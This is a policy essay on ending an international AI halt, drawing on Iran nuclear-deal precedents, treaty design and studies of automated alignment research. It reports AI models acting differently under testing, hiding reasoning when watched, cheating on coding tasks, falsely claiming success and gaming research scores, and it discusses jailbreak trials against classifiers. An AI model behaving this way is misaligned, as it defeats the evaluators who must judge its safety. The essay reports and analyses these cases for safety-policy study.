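The IAEA never reached the Broader Conclusion for Iran. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, as the Council of the EU records in *Iran's nuclear agreement*. In February 2021 Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments. It went on to enrich uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for weapons, and its stockpile grew to nearly 50 times the deal's limit. Although Iran was far outside the limits, the UN's missile restrictions still lapsed on Transition Day in October 2023, according to the timetable in the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*.

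The resolution itself was due to expire last, on 18 October 2025. Until then, any participant could use a procedure known as snapback to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. Once a participant complained of significant non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member therefore could not block the sanctions with its veto, as it normally could, because vetoing that resolution would bring them back.

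France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure on 28 August. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but they thought Iran did not engage seriously. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, as the Arms Control Association reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, three weeks before the snapback procedure would have expired.

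Governments still disagree about how the arrangement ended. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records the competing claims. The three European countries say that the old sanctions are back in force. China, Iran and Russia say that the procedure was legally flawed and that the resolution expired on 18 October, along with all its restrictions. The Security Council has permanent members on both sides, so it is unlikely to settle the matter.

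The expiry date probably contributed to the confrontation. A government that might want to restore sanctions had to do so by October or lose the power for good, however promising the talks were. A fixed end to an AI halt could create similar pressure and would give developers a date to prepare for.

Snapback is nevertheless a useful idea for a council that works by consensus. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a lasting change to the ceiling. If they raised it under a snapback rule, they would have to agree again to keep it raised, and either could restore the old limit by refusing. Snapback would work less well for AI than for sanctions, which can be reimposed immediately. A dangerous model trained under the higher ceiling would still exist after the ceiling came down.

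### Nuclear safeguards, which have no end date

Iran's basic duty to accept inspectors outlasted the deal because it comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. A standard safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state remains in the NPT. In an interview that Iran International reported in September 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi called Iran's obligations "permanent" and said they went beyond the issue of snapback.

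The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which a conference of its parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote, as part of a package that included commitments on disarmament and regular reviews. By then they had 25 years of experience with a technology whose dangers had changed little. An AI treaty could include a similar conference, but its members would be deciding whether to keep giving up something that many of them wanted.

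Safeguards can become lighter without ending. Inspectors stop tracking material that has been used up or diluted beyond recovery. They can also reduce routine inspections in a state for which the IAEA has reached the Broader Conclusion, which it must renew each year. An AI inspectorate could similarly stop tracking chips that no longer worked, and visit less often where it had found no problems for many years.

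North Korea has shown how a state can escape safeguards that have no end date. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. Many states, including the United States, do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but the dispute has had little practical effect because inspectors have no access either way.

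A state can also remain in the NPT while inspections there largely stop. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA halted all fieldwork in Iran for safety reasons, and the United States later joined the attacks. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspectors would return to the bombed sites. Iran cancelled the agreement two months later, after the agency's board demanded full access, as the Arms Control Association reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began in February 2026. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant that September but had no access to other facilities. Iran's parliament was ready to pass a law leaving the NPT if the country's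 leaders decided to, Kommersant reported in *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

About 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is now unaccounted for. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Their right to do so never expired, but they cannot be certain what happened while they were away. AI inspectors would have the same problem if they lost track of a large stock of chips. MIRI's draft would allow states to attack prohibited hardware as a last resort, but an attack might destroy some of the chips and leave inspectors unable to find the rest.

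Iran also insists that inspectors' information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It refuses to discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens its nuclear sites. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese intelligence services would see everything the inspectors collect. A smaller country that feared an attack might decide that declaring a data centre would make it a target.

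Nuclear inspectors can look for similar quantities of material for decades. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because they would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters as training became more efficient. Bomb designs have improved since 1945, but none works with only a gram of uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure, Iran's missing stockpile, which contains about 264 kg of it, could make ten.

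## Conditions for relaxing or lifting the limits

Governments that plan to lift a halt once it is safe need criteria for judging when that is. Critics complain that people who call for a pause seldom offer any. Jungpil Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, made this complaint about the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. He argued that a pause without such criteria is "merely a deferral", and asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well researchers would have to understand the inside of a model, and which institutions would have to exist first.

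Hahn was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier that month. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and that it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is less than the call for a worldwide pause that Hahn describes, but he is right that Anthropic sets no conditions for ending one. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, then leaves all of this to later conversations with policymakers, researchers and other companies. It wants alignment research and society to have time to keep up with the technology, but gives no way to tell when they have caught up.

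On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay will continue if he is not satisfied with progress on security by then. This is a kind of exit condition, but Anthropic both sets it and judges whether it has been met. Competition can also change a company's standards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Rival governments would want a condition that none of them could reinterpret alone.

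Hahn doubts that the United States and China would agree to a pause, because competition between them makes compliance irrational for both. Clear terms for ending the pause would not remove that problem, but they might make joining easier. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement about how a treaty would end as an obstacle to reaching one.

### The conditions on offer

Some calls for a pause name conditions for ending it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have developers stop certain work whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The campaign group PauseAI wants the pause to last until there is a good enough consensus on how to build aligned AI, however powerful, and there are systems for building it carefully and democratically. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* also describes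 stating the conditions in advance as a safeguard against a pause that goes on too long.

The best-known conditions are in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". They set no percentage for either condition, and do not specify which scientists or which countries' publics would count. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' polling 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That polling measured support for the ban, so lifting it would require a poll with a different question,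 and the result could depend heavily on the wording. Companies could pay for advertising or favourable research to get the ban lifted, and a determined minority of scientists could try to keep it in place by denying that a consensus existed.

In MIRI's longer list, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. Leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentrated power or international stability. Even if alignment were solved quickly, Scher and colleagues expect that governments would want at least several years to work on these other problems.

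Each extra condition guards against another danger but gives opponents of relaxing the limits another way to block it. Suppose there were four conditions, each with a 70% chance of being satisfied within 20 years. If the conditions were independent, the chance of satisfying all four in that time would be only 24%.

The draft treaty's articles on revision and duration do not include MIRI's list. They give the treaty unlimited duration, let the council amend it by consensus and require a review conference every three years. The list could therefore guide the council, but the United States and China would decide. Scher and colleagues think the consensus rule protects the treaty against short-term pressure to weaken it. The rule would also let either country keep the limit in place after the world had met every condition, much as a single permanent member of the Security Council could keep the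 embargo on Iraq in place.

### What makes a good condition

Finke's survey contains the most systematic analysis of the problem so far. He imagines that the NATO states and China cap training compute and raise the cap in steps, each time they meet a condition for relaxing it. Some countries with weaker AI industries do not join. Members cannot switch off one another's data centres, so the main penalty for a violation is damage to the government's reputation.

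He would judge a condition by four criteria. It is accurate if members can satisfy it only when the danger really has been dealt with, however hard developers try to meet it on paper or opponents try to stop them. It is verifiable if all members can recognise when they have satisfied it and trust the evidence. It preserves sovereignty if a government whose view of AI changes has a plausible way out, since a government without one is more likely to cheat. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

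Conditions that track the danger more accurately tend to be harder to verify. Everyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date gives no information about the danger. The state of alignment research is far more informative, though experts may disagree about it for years.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Governments with that much fear would tolerate inspections and unfamiliar arrangements. He also assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI, which makes it more important to know when development can safely resume. Less worried governments might put sovereignty first and prefer an easy exit to one based on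 an accurate judgment of safety.

### Seven conditions and how to game them

Finke rates seven types of condition. "Preparedness" is his term for safety research together with society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
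| Right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A shared global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

He rates the precedent for a treaty with no relaxation condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Medium fits his example better, since the UN Charter has no termination clause and has lasted since 1945.

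A treaty that set no condition for lifting its limits could still end if every member consented, but any member could refuse or demand concessions for agreeing. A state that the halt protected from a stronger rival would have reason to refuse even after the danger had passed.

If the treaty had a fixed time limit, developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. Finke warns that members might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. The expiry date would also give lobbyists an obvious time to press governments not to renew the treaty.

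Withdrawal clauses usually let each government decide for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. A government could help cause such events. For example, it might let chips reach a friendly country outside the treaty and then cite that country's progress as its reason to withdraw.

If a rule tied relaxation to a period without AI-related incidents, anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause some. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. People who wanted the halt to end could conceal incidents or blame them on users rather than on the AI. Even an accurate record would be weak evidence, since people can learn little about more powerful models from the safe use of permitted ones. Finke makes this last point himself, so his medium rating for accuracy seems generous.

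If the limits could be relaxed only once a global AI project existed, a country whose membership was essential could keep them in place by refusing to join. Governments eager to relax them could instead set up a project in name only. Governments would still have to decide what the project itself was allowed to build.

If the conditions were left for later, governments would fight over them in the body that drafts them. Governments could appoint loyal experts to that body, withhold information from it or argue over procedure until time ran out.

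### Expert councils and technical tests

Progress in preparedness is the only type of condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but someone has to judge that progress. He considers a council of AI safety experts that would meet regularly and have to approve any relaxation of the limits.

The council could estimate the overall risk, such as the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As Finke words the rule, the agreement would end if the risk were substantially lower with it in place. This must be a slip, because that is when the agreement is most useful. The sensible rule would end the agreement once it no longer reduced the risk by much.

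Governments might still reject the council's answer. Some would worry more about mass unemployment and others about AI escaping human control, and some would accept more risk than the experts would. Finke expects governments to see the council as a limit on their sovereignty, which might discourage them from joining. The choice of experts would also matter a great deal, because informed estimates of the danger differ widely. If a council of nine decided by majority vote, replacing one or two members whose estimates were near the middle could change the result.

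Finke's alternative is to have the council judge whether researchers have solved particular problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One candidate is to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements, as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023. A valid proof would be hard to dispute, although people could still argue about whether the requirements were the right ones. But many developers treat this approach as intractable, so a treaty that required such a proof might never relax its limits.

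Another possible condition is a full account of the concepts, or "features", that a model uses to produce its outputs. Most researchers who study the inside of models study these features, but they have no agreed way to tell when such an account is complete.

Conditions could also depend on how well a model resists misuse. Finke describes a 2025 trial of constitutional classifiers, a defence against harmful requests. Testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours looking for ways round it. None got harmful answers in all ten test cases, although they often succeeded in some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated every test case within five days. Whoever chose the testers and set the time limit could therefore strongly influence whether a model passed.

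The model might also behave differently because it is being tested. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A treaty that relied on such tests would need other evidence of safety, and would have to give the final decision to someone other than the developer.

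Finke does not think any of these technical conditions would be enough alone. He also suggests requiring each government to report how it would handle the effects of advanced AI on jobs and international relations. Inspectors could easily confirm that a report existed, but would have trouble judging whether the plan would work.

Governments might not need conditions for relaxing the limits if they restricted dangerous capabilities directly, for instance by banning AI that can copy itself without human help. Systems without those capabilities would then be legal from the start. But Finke concedes that nobody has defined levels of capability in a way that resists gaming.

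### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends imposing the cap first and working out the conditions later. The agreement would last five years. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and would need the members' acceptance. If members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

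Finke borrows the idea of postponing the hard decisions from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But he thinks AI moves too fast for governments to wait for research before imposing any limits. Over the five years, the organisation would also see how the cap affected safety research, which might help it write better conditions.

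However, the change of order means that if negotiations failed in Finke's scheme, governments would lose a limit they already had. Failure of the ozone negotiations would have left them no worse off than before.

Finke requires members' consent because he thinks an organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too strict or too lax. He does not explain why the term should be five years. Holliday told Nautilus that the researchers have about ten years in mind for the hardwired pause. However, their estimate in Mint is of how long a pause could hold, which may be shorter or longer than safety research needs. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially compared with the present race, but might still be too short.

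### Why four months' notice

Finke derives the notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. He supposes that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members should be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier data centre took only about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the fastest builder finished.

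The calculation leaves no time for detecting the project or arguing about what it means. If a member's intelligence services took two months to notice the construction, the member would remain bound for two months after the site opened. But the rival would still have to train its model, which can take several more months for a frontier model.

The result also depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes that a run at the limit would need about as much computing as one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. At the training speed used earlier, 1,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days, and they would fit in an existing building. Under MIRI's limit, four months' notice would not guarantee that a member could respond in time. A much shorter notice period would make the treaty easier to abandon.

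Better monitoring would ease this problem. If members could see a rival's chips accumulating a year ahead, they could accept a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

MIRI's draft treats withdrawal as a danger to everyone else. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still take action against it after it left. A state that obeyed these rules would gain no advantage in a race by withdrawing, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China obey them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and switches that would let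 each of the two powers permanently disable the other's clusters.

### A disagreement in year five

Suppose the agreement begins in 2028. In 2033 the organisation proposes to raise the cap tenfold once a model has withstood six months of public attacks and two-thirds of an expert panel agree that larger models can be aligned. China and the European members accept. The United States, under pressure from its AI companies, thinks the conditions cannot be met and wants the cap raised immediately. China could just as easily be the one objecting, with the United States in favour.

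The conditions fail because the members do not all agree. Every member except the United States proposes a two-year extension, but that also needs unanimous agreement, and the United States refuses. Finke does not say what happens next. Since he recommends that the agreement end after five years, the natural reading is that it expires, even though all the other members wanted to keep it.

The United States would only have to fear that outcome less than the others did. If China put the chance of catastrophe at 20% after an expiry and at 10% under weak conditions, it would have good reason to accept those conditions. The least worried member could therefore set the standard for everyone, which would reduce accuracy, Finke's most important criterion.

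Finke suggests that members could require agreement only from a chosen group. This would stop a small country from blocking the conditions. It would not help much against the United States or China, because either could withdraw on four months' notice if it lost the vote, and the treaty could hardly survive without it.

Members could instead keep the cap by default until they agreed to change it. The most cautious member would then have the advantage, and the halt might never end. Letting members withdraw on four months' notice would reduce this danger, but it would also weaken the protection. The United States could still leave, though it would have to announce its withdrawal, claim that extraordinary events justified it and give the others time to respond. If members keep to the treaty mainly to protect their reputations, as Finke assumes, these requirements might deter a government that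 would be willing to let a deadline pass.

A treaty meant to last until AI is safe would defeat its purpose if it expired without agreement. Five years of research might still make the eventual AI safer, and governments might refuse to sign a longer treaty. But AI methods would have become more efficient by then, so the race would restart with more dangerous systems within reach, just as inspections ended.

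A better clause would separate the inspections from the cap. If members were deadlocked in year five, the cap could rise by a fixed amount each year while inspectors kept their access and the register of chips stayed in force. The most impatient member would get some of what it wanted, and the others would have time to react, especially if governments had already phased out most of their training-capable chips.

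## Ending the halt when alignment research succeeds

The most direct way to end a halt safely is to solve alignment while it lasts. Governments could then lift the limits because developers would know how to build a superintelligence that does what they intend. Whoever confirms this would need to know what would count as a solution. Researchers might prove that a system is safe, learn how it works inside, or build a long record of predicting and fixing failures.

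### What would count as success

A mathematical guarantee of safety would be the strongest evidence that alignment research has succeeded. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets a safety requirement, and people could check the proof without trusting the AI. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of the outcomes to avoid, and a verifier that proves how unlikely the AI is to cause them. A concrete test would be a proof that a particular system has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a specified catastrophe.

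Nobody is close to passing that test. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, but frontier models are vastly bigger, and "safe" is much harder to define than "largest". Even a valid safety proof would cover only the dangers in its specification, and only if its model of the world was accurate.

Interpretability researchers try to infer a model's goals and reasoning from its internal computation. One way to test their methods is to hide a goal in a model and see whether researchers can find it. Anthropic did this in March 2025 with four teams. Three could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, and did not find it. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained clues. To declare a superintelligence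 safe, researchers would have to be confident that it had no hidden goal. In other work that month, Anthropic traced how a model reached particular answers, but got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

A track record would be easier to obtain. Before developers trained a new model, researchers would write down which failures they expected and which fixes they thought would work, then later count how often they were right. After 100 correct predictions in a row, they could be 95% confident that their error rate was below 3%. They would need about 300 to be equally confident that it was below 1%. This reasoning assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and a superintelligence might not.

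The record so far is not encouraging. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests of two recent models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Developers already knew that earlier models behaved this way.

A halt would also make it harder to build the years-long track record that MIRI suggests waiting for. It would cap the compute used in new training runs, so researchers would practice mostly on models trained with less compute than those already in use.

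### Whether a halt would starve safety research

Scher and colleagues think solving alignment could take decades. They point out that developers have yet to solve far easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. They expect much harder problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do much of it. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". The first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to believe that the AIs doing the research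 were either aligned or under control, and Scher and colleagues doubt that people could get such assurance.

Some critics of MIRI's draft would rather keep developing AI slowly, under supervision. They accept that a halt might have to last for decades but don't think it must. They argue that alignment research needs computing power, money, talent and more capable models, as well as time. More capable models are better research assistants and better subjects for experiments. A strict halt would deny researchers these models, and the ban on AI research might also slow alignment research. The critics therefore say that MIRI's halt has no good way to end, because it would hold back the work that could produce the solution the world was waiting for. They would instead use the most capable models that researchers could show to be under control.

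Defenders of a halt reply that the international body could make exceptions. A safety team that needed more computing power could apply for it, and independent researchers could check whether the experiment was necessary. Defenders also doubt that any AI could be capable enough to do the hardest safety research and still be safe to use.

MIRI and its critics could both accept that the hardest problems appear only in very capable models. MIRI sees this as a reason not to build those models, while its critics see it as a reason to approach them gradually, since researchers may never solve a problem they cannot observe.

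The danger of slower research depends on how long the halt can last. Suppose that solving alignment would take 10 years with more capable models and 30 years without them, and that the restrictions have a 3% chance of failing each year. The restrictions would have a 74% chance of lasting 10 years and a 40% chance of lasting 30. If any early failure led to disaster, using the more capable models would be better unless they carried at least a 46% risk of catastrophe. With a 1% yearly chance of failure, that threshold would be 18%.

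These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the critics worry about fragile agreements. Some of these critics have run war games in which such agreements often broke down, though this is weak evidence about real governments because war games reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them. MIRI would also dispute the assumption that more capable models could cut the time needed to 10 years.

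### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

A halt would do less harm to safety research if existing models could do much of the work. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tested this in several experiments in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that, with little human involvement, reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects this work to the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people.

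In the most detailed study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, and tried to reduce each one in a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It would then train the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. The agents were not allowed to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

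A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

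For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the trained models also did better in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

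Improvement did not mean a complete cure. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly due to luck. But the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a human researcher.

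A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the reported results came from these cases. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

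In the experiment most relevant to future models, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which makes the result less impressive. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

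The study's title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out an important qualification in the paper's title, "well-characterized". The agents worked on failures that people had already identified and knew how to measure.

### What existing models could do during a halt

Little in this study would have needed more computing power than MIRI's draft allows. A thirty-minute run on an H200 uses at most about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so 1,601 such runs would total at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the level at which supervision begins. Running Opus 4.8 to do the research would count as inference, which the draft leaves largely unrestricted.

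The research restrictions could be a bigger obstacle. The draft's exemption for research on particular applications does not mention alignment. The draft restricts better training methods only if they would significantly increase general capabilities or greatly reduce the computing power needed. Most of the methods in the study would probably be allowed, but the treaty's technical staff would have to decide. Supervised runs would be limited to approved methods, so researchers would need permission before trying a new one in a large run. An explicit exemption for alignment research and a fast approval process would answer part of the critics' objection.

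A halt that left models like Opus 4.8 in use would therefore not stop alignment research. But if the halt had begun in 2025, Opus 4.8 would not exist. Delaying a halt would give safety researchers better assistants but also bring the world closer to the systems the halt is meant to prevent.

The study does not answer the critics' main point, which is about failures that existing models do not show. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no tests because they are new in the most capable models, or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict the failures of the next. During a halt, researchers could test it on existing generations but could not find out whether it was right about a much stronger model.

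### Convincing results that are wrong

Automated research might also produce a solution that looks right but is not. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research were not sabotaging it. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess whether the next one is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. A persuasive but mistaken assessment would be worse than finding no solution, because people would not know that they had failed and could deploy a misaligned system.

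Experts can check the answers to some research tasks, such as proving a theorem. Other tasks, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a superintelligence, have no clear criteria, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. AI trained on these judgements will learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, and the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

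Combining many results is another source of error. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then look for signs of it and find none. Each study had a 50% chance of catching a scheming model and no chance of a false alarm. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies could not have detected anything. The chance of scheming is then still about 1 in 40, and hundreds more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

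A halt would reduce the pressure on reviewers to approve large amounts of AI-written research quickly, and it would give independent groups time to try different theories. But time alone may not expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory overturned the idea. Alignment researchers cannot safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to deploy a superintelligence and see how it behaves.

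During the halt, researchers could still use existing models to test ways of supervising AI research. One approach, scalable oversight, breaks a difficult judgement into easier parts, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Researchers could test whether this helps non-experts judge work that experts can already evaluate. They could also ask a model to reproduce research that people completed after its training data ended. A halt would make this second test easier in one respect, because new research would accumulate while the models stayed the same.

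In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues for using AI first on empirical work, including work on better ways to evaluate AI research, which seems a sensible use of a halt. Bowkis and colleagues would still want to know whether success on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Mathematical guarantees would avoid this problem for the proof itself, but not for the choice of specification.

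The risk of ending a halt also depends on how far governments raise the capability limit at once. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine depends on each generation of models being only slightly more capable than the last. If governments went straight from existing models to superintelligence after a long halt, researchers would have to judge a system far beyond anything they had studied. Raising the limit in steps would reduce that gap, but each step would be another chance to make a mistake. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be only about 60%.

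### When understanding makes AI cheaper first

Progress in interpretability research could shorten the time available to finish it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that studying existing models might help people design AI deliberately instead of growing it through training, but they expect the research to make training more efficient first. They offer no example, but the forecast is plausible. A researcher may need to understand only one useful mechanism to make training cheaper, but nearly all of a model's mechanisms to rule out a hidden goal.

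By the earlier formula for sudden jumps, an insight that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten would make the compute limit fail 2.1 years sooner if efficiency was tripling every year, or 8.8 years sooner if the research ban had slowed efficiency growth to a factor of 1.3 a year. The insight would be worth spreading only if it brought a solution to alignment closer by more than that.

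Some provisions in MIRI's draft could help. Its technical body could let sensitive interpretability work continue under monitoring, and each member state would have to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. But secrecy would make a solution harder to confirm, because fewer researchers could look for mistakes. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to lift the limits based on research that its own scientists could not examine.

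## Ending the halt with enhanced or emulated human minds

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's scientists could align a superintelligence, however long a halt lasted. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work would choose a plausible but wrong idea, and that the mistake would kill everyone. He and Soares would therefore use the halt to make some people much more intelligent, so that those people could solve alignment on the first attempt. A related proposal, whole brain emulation, would run a detailed model of a human brain on a computer. An emulated researcher might think faster than a living one and could be copied.

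### Four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares assume in *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It) that alignment is solvable, but not by anyone now alive. But nobody has shown that a solution exists, and ordinary researchers might find one if they had several decades and good experiments. Enhancement makes a difference only if existing people can't solve the problem and somewhat smarter people could.

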